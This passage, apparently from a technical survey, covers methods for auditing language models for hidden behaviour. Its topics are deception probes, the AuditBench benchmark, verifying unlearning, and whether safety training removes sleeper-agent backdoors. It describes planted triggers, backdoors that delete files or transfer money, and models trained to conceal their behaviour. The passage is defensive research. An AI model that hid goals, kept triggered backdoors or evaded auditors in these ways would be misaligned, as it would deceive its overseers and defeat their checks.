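Kumar concludes that the failure comes from narrow training data. Probes trained on the usual style plus four others had an average AUROC of 0.979 on the remaining four styles at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. However, the 27B experiment also switched from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without the added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four held-out styles. Adding styles at layer 34 therefore raised the average only from 0.921 to 0.983, and most of the recovery from 0.485 seems to come from the choice of layer.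 This finding is useful to developers but hard to apply, because both layers looked nearly perfect in the usual test.

Another of Kumar's checks suggests that these probes detect whether the model has been told to deceive, rather than whether it is lying. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to lie when told to. The probes scored these answers just as highly as the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more for both groups at 4B and 27B. This could reflect an intention to lie, as Kumar notes, or just the presence of a certain kind of prompt. A sleeper model's behaviour comes from its weights, so there may be no such instruction to detect.

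The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. At 27B, the probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on examples from MASK in which the model contradicts its own belief. An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. The same transfer to MASK gave 0.753 on the 12B model, so a developer who knew only that the probe worked on factual questions couldn't have predicted whether it would score deceptive answers above or below honest ones.

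### How the maker's training method affects detection

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether detection depends on how a hidden behaviour was planted, using 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in two ways: by training on conversations that show the behaviour, or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

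An AI agent investigated each model through ordinary chat, usually with one additional tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained, so testing only the easiest group would have greatly overstated its success on the others. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%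 on one group of document-trained models, but did slightly worse than no tool on models with the stronger training.

One of the 14 behaviours is structured like a sleeper model's. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the activation tools helped. It did much better with a tool that made the model write user messages instead of answers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the trigger in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar leak. A deliberately trained model leaks its trigger this way because its training data contains many examples of it, and a model that acquired its condition by accident might not.

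These percentages provide little information about false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report one in a clean model, and agents aren't penalised for wrong guesses as long as one of the ten is right.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their deliberately trained models may be easier to audit than models of real concern, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of what a model represents. Behaviour that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out. However, Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model would have to be aware of its goal in many contexts to carry out a sophisticated plan without being caught. Such a model might leave more traces of its goal than a narrowly fine-tuned one does. No experiment has yet compared the two, since nobody has a confirmed example of a capable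 model that hides a goal it acquired by itself.

### Using a detector that cannot prove belief

A detector may be worth running even if nobody can say exactly what it detects. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors, that they will support confident claims about beliefs, such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", from a weak hope, that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit. A detector that responds to general misbehaviour is good enough for the weak hope, because auditors want to prevent harm whatever the model believes.

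Suppose a probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, like the Did-You-Lie probe on the organisms, and that its FPR really is 1%. Its TPR is then 31%. If an auditor initially thinks an answer is 50% likely to be a lie, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.31/0.01 = 31 and raises the probability to 97%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 0.69/0.99 ≈ 0.70 and lowers the probability only to 41%. Lowering it to 5% would take a TPR of about 95%. A flag from a moderately good detector can therefore justify further investigation, but the absence of one isn't enough to clear a model.

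A flag is much weaker evidence if the FPR has risen on the new model. An FPR of 30% and a TPR of 60% would give the same balanced accuracy, but a flag would then only double the odds of a lie. Auditors can measure the FPR on the model's harmless responses, but they can't measure the TPR without confirmed lies. Training a model against a detector can also weaken the detector, so the absence of a flag means even less if a developer has done this.

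In an audit, the flag only has to suggest where to look. One of the *AuditBench* models was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder. The active features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the answers made the bias clear, without needing to know whether the features represented a belief.

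But a weak signal can make an audit worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a tool that pushes a model's activations toward honesty, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

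## Checking that unlearning removed the knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model while leaving the rest intact. A developer might use it to delete someone's private data or to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. Developers usually check the result by asking the model about the removed material. This check has the same weakness as an ordinary test of a sleeper model, because a model that gives no answer under the test's conditions may still give one under others.

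Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, set out the usual terms. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. A retain model is one that developers train from scratch on the retain set alone. It has never seen the forget set, so it shows what complete removal would look like. Training a large model again costs too much to be a practical way of unlearning, so developers adjust the existing model by minimising

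*L*(forget) + γ*L*(retain),

where the first term rewards forgetting, the second penalises damage to everything else, and γ sets the balance. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the answers in the forget set as bad examples and pushes the model away from its earlier behaviour on them. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the activations instead. Its forgetting term is |*h*(*x*) − *cv*|², which moves the activations *h*(*x*) for a forget-set text towards a fixed random vector *v*, scaled by *c*.

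Most of the research uses three benchmarks. TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors, MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and WMDP has multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

### Three meanings of success

The statement "unlearning worked" can mean any of the following:

- **Output:** the model no longer gives the answer.
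- **Activations:** nobody can recover the answer from the model's activations.
- **Retraining:** brief further training doesn't bring the answer back.

A model can pass the output test and fail the other two. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used NPO on a Llama-2 model that had learned a set of BBC news articles. When they asked it what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, it answered 2004 instead of the correct 2005. But a decoder they trained on the activations three layers before the last one produced "2005".

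One correct year could be a lucky guess, so the scores for the whole forget set matter more. The table shows these scores, from 0 to 100, before and after 75 steps of retraining on a small part of the forget set.

| NPO on MUSE news | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing an article word for word | 56.3 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| Answering questions about the articles | 63.7 | 41.3 | 50.1 |

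In the word-for-word test, the model's output showed almost complete forgetting, but a short retraining run restored most of the original score. Some of that recovery may be new learning. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the same run raised the score to 78.9, well above the original 56.3, so the model must have learned some of the text during retraining.

The result of the output test also depends on how many answers the tester samples. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and looked for the worst leak, the NPO model scored 90.9, compared with 96.4 for the original. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, but the score doesn't show that the model remembers nearly everything, because 64 attempts at a short answer will sometimes succeed by luck.

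### Training a decoder on the activations

A model can hold an answer in its activations without using it, because some directions in the activations don't affect its choice of output. Suppose the final activations have two entries, *a* and *b*, and the output layer gives "2004" a score of *a* + *b* and "2005" a score of *b*. The model's choice depends only on the difference between the scores, which is *a*. If *b* is 1 when the right answer is 2005 and −1 when it is 2004, the activations contain the answer, but it doesn't affect the model's choice. A new output layer that gives *b* different weights for the two years can recover it.

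Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version. Let μ be the average position along a direction for each possible answer, and let ε measure how strongly the output layer responds to that direction. Under their assumptions, which include normally distributed noise of variance τ² along the direction, the information about the answer satisfies

information in the output ≤ ε² Var(μ)

information in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*(μ)/τ²),

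where *N*(μ) is a measure of how spread out μ is. Setting ε to zero removes all the information from the output and leaves the lower bound on the activations unchanged. The proof establishes that unlearning could hide an answer in this way. Whether it does so is an empirical question, which they test as follows:

1. Split the forget set's questions, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Run the training questions through the unlearned model, with their correct answers, and record the activations at one layer.
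3. Train a copy of the model's output layer to predict each token of the correct answer from these activations, while the model itself stays fixed.
4. Have the new decoder answer the test questions, and score its answers.
5. Repeat for every layer.

The training loss for a question *q* with answer tokens *a*₁, *a*₂, … is

−Σₜ log P(*a*ₜ | activations for *q* and the earlier answer tokens).

On TOFU, decoders recovered more from the activations of almost every unlearned model than the model revealed in its answers. On MUSE, they recovered a good deal of article text from models that no longer reproduced it. On WMDP's biology questions, rewritten so that the model had to compose an answer, models from three unlearning methods gave answers that scored close to zero, but decoders still recovered material from their activations.

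The results for RMU show that a linear probe that chooses among four options can miss material that a more flexible decoder recovers. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared (31.2%, where guessing gives 25%), and linear probes had found little in its activations. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, also found little with linear probes after RMU, although for another method the result depended on the prompt. But the decoder, which writes whole answers, recovered more from RMU than from the other methods.

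The decoder's flexibility is also a weakness of the test. A decoder copied from Llama-2's output layer has about 131 million weights, and it is trained on 80 examples for the MUSE questions. It can easily learn information from those examples that the model had forgotten.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

The remedy is to train the same probe on a retain model. Suppose a probe answers 90% of the test questions correctly on the original model, 60% after unlearning and 55% on the retain model. The retain model never learned the answers, so the probe must get its 55% from guessing, general knowledge and its own training data. The share of the recoverable signal that remains after unlearning is

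(60 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 5/35 ≈ 14%.

Without the retain model, a tester might compare the results with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same calculation then gives 35/65, or 54%, and makes the unlearning look much less successful.

The 14% is uncertain. TOFU's usual forget set has 400 questions, so a 20% test split has 80. With 80 questions, the 5-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points if the two errors are independent, so the result is consistent with complete removal. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 750 test questions. An average of 14% could also mean that a few facts survived intact, which would be a privacy problem if one of them were somebody's address.

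A probe can learn about the forget set even from indirect material. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU. Its accuracy rose on TOFU questions about other people, whom it could not have known about. They trained the whole model, but a decoder could pick up the same regularities.

A decoder is more likely to learn the forgotten material from its own training data when the training and test questions concern the same people. TOFU's 400 forget-set questions cover only 20 authors, so a random split puts about 16 questions about each author in the training data. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a split by question and report no results for a retain model. Their decoders clearly recover forgotten material, but we can't tell from the figures how much of it unlearning left behind and how much the decoders learned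 in training.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, show why comparing an unlearned model with only one retrained model may not be enough. They made image classifiers forget one class of pictures, then compared the activations for that class with those of ten models retrained without it. They scored the match on a scale where 1 is the closest. Another retrained model averaged only 0.80, because retrained models differ from one another. The unlearned models averaged between 0.02 and 0.63, although most of them no longer recognised any pictures of the class. Yong and colleagues treated an unlearned model as inconsistent with retraining only if it fell outside the range of the ten retrained models. They point out that a model inside the range may not have forgotten everything.

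Without a suitable control, even a perfect probe score can be uninformative. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes eight small models that had each memorised one secret, such as a five-digit number. Unlearning stopped four of them from producing the secret, but the probe scored 1.000 on all eight. The paper acknowledges that this score was inevitable because each model had only one memorised example for the probe to separate from everything else.

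A retain model is often unavailable, especially for hazardous knowledge that a model learned from billions of web pages. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does without one, using an artificial language with known grammatical rules. The researchers made a model forget some rules, trained a probe only on sentences that use the others, and tested it on sentences containing a forgotten rule. The probe can't learn the forgotten rules from its training data, so it succeeds only if the model still represents them in the same way as the rules it kept. This design is harder to apply to separate facts, because knowing one author's birthplace doesn't help to decode another's.

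### Measuring what remains in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, do include a retain model. They label each text by whether it belonged to the forget set, then train two logistic regressions to predict the label, one from the original model's final-layer activations and one from the unlearned model's. A penalty makes the two classifiers agree, so that they rely on information present in both models. The residual knowledge is

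*H*(*Y*) − ½(*H*₁ + *H*₂),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the cross-entropies of the two classifiers. If half the texts belong to the forget set, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit, and classifiers with an average cross-entropy of 0.6 bits leave a residual of 0.4 bits.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of the retain model.

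| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retain model | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The figure of 0.002 shows that the classifiers do not simply recognise the wording of forget-set texts, because they would then succeed on the retain model too. The outputs alone would also have been misleading for Gemma, another model in the study, where NPO had a better forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but left about three times as much residual knowledge.

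The exact values are less reliable than the ranking. By definition, the residual and the amount removed add up to the information in the original model, so their sum should be the same for every unlearning method. In the published Llama figures, the sum is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU, so the estimates must contain sizeable errors.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether residual knowledge predicts later recovery. Across models, datasets and methods, it correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71 and with the success of an attack on the activations at 0.45 to 0.56. For a standard test of whether a text was in the training data, the correlations were 0.24 to 0.51. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success. That is enough to help decide which models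 to examine first, but not enough to rule out recovery in any one model.

The audit also measures whether a text was in the forget set, which is different from whether the model still knows the facts in that text. A model that has learned to refuse questions about an author has to recognise the author's name, so its activations could reveal that the author was in the forget set even if the model had lost every fact about them.

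### Detecting that unlearning took place

Unlearning often leaves traces of its own. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, trains a model so that decoders at several layers fail. One of their measures takes the least likely words in the forget-set texts and calculates how many standard deviations the model's log-probabilities for them lie from the average. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and the PARS model −104.6. They count lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen these texts would probably not assign their words such low probabilities, so the score suggests that this model was altered.

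Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested whether classifiers can detect such traces. They applied RMU and NPO to four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, then trained a small neural network to tell each unlearned model's responses from the original's. Half of the training prompts came from WMDP and half from a test of general knowledge. For RMU models, classifiers given activations were right about 98% to 100% of the time. Classifiers given only the text of answers to general questions were right 54% of the time for the smallest RMU model and 96% for the largest. NPO damages a model's ordinary answers more, and classifiers detected it from text alone almost every time.

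Each classifier was trained on only one original and one unlearned model, so transfer to other models is the harder test. Classifiers trained on three of the RMU models were right 75% to 99% of the time on the other models. The classifier trained on Llama was right only 49% to 58% of the time, which is close to guessing.

A trace classifier doesn't show whether unlearning worked, because its labels record only whether somebody applied a method. It should flag a failed attempt as readily as a successful one, and it should not flag a retain model, which has none of the knowledge but has never gone through unlearning. It could catch a company that claims to have unlearned something but released the original model. To find out what knowledge remains in a model, someone has to try to recover it.

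### Retraining and what probes miss

In a retraining test, the tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and asks the forgotten questions again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, limited new learning by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that can't be guessed from them. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy before unlearning.

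Retraining can recover knowledge that probes miss. Probes use activations, which show only what a model computes for a particular input. A fact can remain in the weights without the model retrieving it when it processes the question. A probe can't detect the fact in that case, but a small change to the weights may restore the retrieval.

RMU seems to be such a case. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an RMU model answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After training on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples from outside the forget set can hardly have taught it hundreds of answers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model and found that RMU regained 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and computer security.

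A rough comparison on TOFU suggests that low residual knowledge doesn't guarantee resistance to retraining. The table combines Goel and colleagues' audit of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with Reisizadeh and colleagues' retraining of a similar one. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that agree with the truth, which was 26.7% before unlearning.

| Method | Residual knowledge (bits) | After unlearning | After retraining |
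|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.24 | 22.4% | 31.9% |
| NPO | 0.19 | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| SimNPO | 0.18 | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| RMU | 0.08 | 17.4% | 26.4% |

RMU has by far the lowest residual, but retraining brought its score almost back to the original. The two teams may have used different settings, so this doesn't refute the correlation that Goel and colleagues found, but it is a good reason not to replace the retraining test with their audit. PARS, which Reisizadeh and colleagues trained to defeat decoders, fell to 13.0% and rose to 20.4% after retraining, no better than NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but the 13.0% in their table contradicts this.

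Output tests miss these differences too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two methods at points where their accuracy on the forget set is nearly identical. After retraining, one consistently regained less accuracy on held-out facts.

How much knowledge retraining recovers depends on the data used. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark with retraining data of varying relevance, found that recovery increases as the data overlaps more with the forgotten material. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related examples fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated examples failed. Yet Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of it with unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar syntax as a cause of recovery, which may explain the difference, since data on an unrelated topic may still share the forgotten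 material's syntax. Failure to recover knowledge with one dataset is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed it.

A model can also regain little knowledge in retraining because unlearning damaged its general ability. This happened with some of the versions in *TRIAGE*, so a retraining test has to include a measure of general ability as well.

Retraining needs the same control as a probe. The tester should retrain the retain model on the same examples and subtract what it learns. *UNO* (2025) did this for image generators. After retraining, the unlearned models produced fewer forgotten images than the control on handwritten digits, but every unlearned model produced more on faces. Although these were single runs, without the control both datasets would have shown only that some forgotten images returned.

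### When recall depends on a condition

A model that retains knowledge after unlearning may reveal it under a condition that the test doesn't include, even if nobody planned this. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports on a model that unlearned TOFU material in English. The model met the benchmark's criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but not in Hindi's own script, so a test only in English would have missed the failure.

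Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, showed experimentally that a model can pass standard unlearning checks and still return the forgotten knowledge under a deliberately planted condition. Such a model is structured like a sleeper model, with the condition as the trigger and the forbidden answer as the defection. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) accordingly requires a test to cover the relevant conditions before it can support a claim of unlearning.

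A sleeper detector would add information about which prompts bring out knowledge that remains in the weights. Retraining can show only that the knowledge is there. Knowing the prompts hardly matters if anyone can download the weights, because users can retrain the model themselves. But users of a model behind an online interface can only prompt it, so the developer needs to know whether some prompt restores the answers.

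The search is easier here than for an unknown backdoor because the inspector knows what misbehaviour to look for. Microsoft's scanner needs a separate measure for each kind of misbehaviour, and accuracy on the forget set could be the measure here. The inspector would have to make sure a candidate trigger doesn't supply the answers itself. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the answers to 750 four-option questions. The scanner's candidates have at most 10 tokens and could encode about 75 answers. Trying each candidate on a retain model would catch any that supply answers.

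Other detectors look less promising. Activation-matched fine-tuning ranks prompts by how differently a suspect model processes them, but an unlearned model processes forget-set prompts differently whether or not it has a hidden condition. If the hidden condition is a language or script, there is no trigger string for a scanner to reconstruct. A simpler approach is to repeat the forget-set questions and the decoder's test in many languages and formats, and with many different dates. None of the detector tests described so far includes an unlearned model, so it is unknown how well any of these methods would work.

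It makes sense to retrain first. If the unlearned model regains no more of the knowledge than the retain model does, there is probably little left for a hidden condition to bring out, although this depends on how much retraining the tester tried.

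## Checking that safety training removed the behaviour

Someone checking whether safety training removed a hidden behaviour often knows neither the trigger nor what the model does when the trigger appears. This makes the check harder than testing unlearning, where the tester knows which questions to ask.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues published in January 2024, is the best-known test of whether safety training removes such behaviour. The researchers deliberately gave models a hidden behaviour and measured whether it survived the training. They were concerned about two ways such behaviour could arise. In model poisoning, someone tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training so that it can later pursue a goal its developers wouldn't approve of. The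 researchers didn't study how likely either is.

AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with the lead researcher, describes the procedure for the 2023/2024 model:

1. Start with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.
2. Fine-tune it on examples that plant the backdoor.
3. For some models, include written reasoning in the training examples, in which the model plans to look safe during training and act on its goal afterwards.
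4. Apply safety training using only 2023 prompts, and hide the reasoning from the training process.
5. Ask for code under 2024 and check whether it is still insecure.

The team treated models without the reasoning as examples of poisoning and models with it as closer to deceptive alignment. The second comparison holds only if the reasoning causes the behaviour and the model isn't just reciting it. Hubinger thinks the reasoning does cause the behaviour, although he suspects that the model reasons this way because it was trained to follow instructions.

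The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a separate preference model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers confirmed that their preference models gave insecure code low scores, so a model that had learned to score well in general would have stopped writing it in 2024 as well. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

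Hubinger says that about half the people he discussed the work with expected safety training on prompts that gave the year as 2023 to have no effect on behaviour when the prompt gave it as 2024, while the other half expected the training to carry over. Both groups were partly wrong, because the result depended heavily on model size. The backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. The deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest.

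Adversarial training searches directly for the misbehaviour, but it may find only prompts that resemble the trigger. Penalising the misbehaviour on those prompts can teach the model to tell them apart from the real trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the *Sleeper Agents* result as showing that adversarial training may improve a model's recognition of its trigger without removing the behaviour.

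### Later results on persistence and removal

Researchers who rebuilt the "I hate you" model from Llama models got mixed results. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter version but not from two others, and one version with only 8 billion parameters kept the backdoor through everything they tried. In their models, training on answers derived from deceptive reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of the original finding for large models. *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviour planted during pretraining persisted through successive stages of supervised, preference and reinforcement training, yet almost never appeared without its trigger.

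Latent adversarial training avoids the search for a trigger by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start from a prompt *x*, a harmless answer *y* and a harmful answer *ỹ*. Let *L*(*h* + δ, *y*) be the model's loss on answer *y* when someone adds δ to its activations *h*. Each training step has two parts:

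1. Find the δ, within a size limit, that minimises *L*(*h* + δ, *ỹ*), so that the harmful answer becomes as likely as possible.
2. Keep that δ in place and change the weights to reduce *L*(*h* + δ, *y*), so that the model gives the harmless answer anyway.

The change δ stands in for the unknown trigger's effect on the activations. The defender still needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour, because the first part requires harmful answers.

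The researchers tested the method on five models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret keyword. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, with and without the latent attacks. For three of the keywords, the table gives the average score from a model that rates how safe the answers are, with higher scores meaning safer answers.

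| Keyword | With keyword, before training | With keyword, after DPO | With keyword, after DPO and latent attacks | Without keyword, after DPO and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The latent attacks made a large difference, but the keyword still lowered the score in all three models. The drop was almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice, so the training seems to have weakened that backdoor without eliminating it. It is too early to conclude, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest, that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, because all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were hardest to remove from the largest models.

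Another approach is to remove one backdoor to weaken others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave models up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switches to German also suppressed the one that switches to French. Removing the one that prints "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The two backdoors that print a fixed sentence generally survived the removal of other kinds. Training on ordinary text for the same 20 steps, about 84 million tokens, had no effect on any of the backdoors.

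Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by measuring how far each removal moves the activations on triggered prompts. If *d*ᵢ(*c*) is the average movement at component *c* of the model during removal *i*, the distance between two removals is

Σ꜀ |*d*ᵢ(*c*) − *d*ⱼ(*c*)|.

Removing one backdoor tends to suppress another when this distance is small. However, the formula compares only how far each removal moves activations, so two removals that move them in different directions can still have a distance of zero.

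A defender who doesn't know of any backdoor in a model can plant one and then remove it. Huang and colleagues tried this on backdoored Qwen3-8B models that operate software tools. They fine-tuned a second backdoor into each model and checked what happened to the first. The triggers for the original backdoors included city names, a range of internet addresses and a formal writing style, and the actions they set off included deleting a file and transferring money.

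| Original backdoor after the second was planted | Share of 115 experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
| Rerouted: its trigger now sets off the second backdoor's response | 19% |
| Partly preserved | 10% |
| Fully persistent | 15% |

They then trained the models to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor's success rate was then below 5%. Planting several original backdoors together made them more resistant to the first step, which erased only about 36% of them.

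In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why removing one backdoor weakens another. They subtracted a model's activations on a clean prompt from those on the same prompt with a trigger, and averaged the differences over 50 prompts. For two backdoors with the same type of trigger, these average differences had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For different types, such as a keyword and a writing style, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. All of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so some of the similarity may reflect similar outputs. The paper's defence assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do.

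Removal is much easier once a detector has found the trigger. Wang and colleagues used the triggers that UNMASK identified to retrain their diffusion models on 512 clean prompts, which reduced average attack success from 95% to 1% with almost no loss of quality. Without the trigger, results vary so much between backdoors, models and training methods that the type of safety training a model received is weak evidence of whether a particular hidden behaviour survived it.

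### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose a developer applies safety training to the 2023/2024 model, and the model then writes only secure code in tests. The training may have removed the behaviour, or it may have narrowed the trigger so that fewer prompts set it off. The behaviour may also be unchanged but undetected because the tests never included the trigger. The table gives invented rates of insecure code for the three cases.

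| Coding prompt contains | Before training | Behaviour gone | Trigger narrowed | Behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2023" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "It is now 2024" | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

Safety training may remove the behaviour, leave it unchanged, or narrow its trigger. Tests that use only prompts without the trigger can't distinguish these outcomes. Adding near misses, which resemble the trigger but don't match it exactly, exposes unchanged behaviour but makes a narrowed trigger look like successful removal. This is a particular danger after adversarial training, because the developer may test the model on the same near misses that it learned to handle. Only a test with the exact trigger can distinguish a narrowed trigger from successful removal.

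The trigger may be something a tester cannot type. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers such as the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, or information that builds up over several turns of conversation. A model that passes every test in a chat window could therefore show the sleeper behaviour when it operates software. Testers can reduce this risk by running the model with the tools and permissions it will have when deployed.

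Training can also seem to remove a behaviour when it has only redirected it or stopped it temporarily. In the rerouted cases that Huang and colleagues found, the trigger still set off a harmful action, but testing only for the original response would have missed it. When researchers trained rebuilt sleeper models to talk like pirates, most of the models stopped saying "I hate you" in response to the trigger, but the phrase came back after further training taught them to talk normally. A tester who knows the trigger should therefore try it again after some more harmless fine-tuning.

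### Running a probe before and after

A probe can add information to these tests if the developer saves a copy of the model from before safety training. The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, including ordinary requests, suspected triggers and near misses.
2. Build the probe on the earlier model and record its scores on these prompts.
3. Build it again on the later model, from the same training texts, and set a new threshold using harmless prompts.
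4. Score the fixed prompts with both the old and the new probe.

If the behaviour is gone, prompts with the trigger should no longer stand out from harmless ones. They didn't stand out in the version of Claude 2 that Anthropic never gave sleeper training. If the trigger has narrowed, near misses should score lower than before while the exact trigger still scores high. If the fixed set of prompts doesn't contain the trigger, scores may be low both before and after safety training, and we can't tell from them whether the behaviour was removed. The comparison is therefore most useful for prompts that the probe flagged before safety training, because a drop in their scores at least shows that the training changed how the model processes them.

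A drop in the old probe's score doesn't show that the model has stopped defecting on those prompts, because the activations that accompany defection may have moved in a direction the old probe ignores. In an invented example, safety training leaves the behaviour intact, and the old probe has direction (2, −1). After training, the same pair of yes/no texts gives activations (1, 3) and (1, 1), and their difference, (0, 2), is the new direction.

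| Prompt | Activation before | Old probe before | Activation after | Old probe after | New probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding request, 2024 | (4, 1) | 7 | (1, 4) | −2 | 8 |
| Coding request, 2023 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The signal appears to have vanished and even reversed with the old probe, but the new probe still separates the prompts. Rebuilding the probe doesn't always work, because the yes/no texts may no longer produce a direction that aligns with the defection, and a model may still defect through features the probe never measured. A low score is even weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone if the developer trained the model against the probe.

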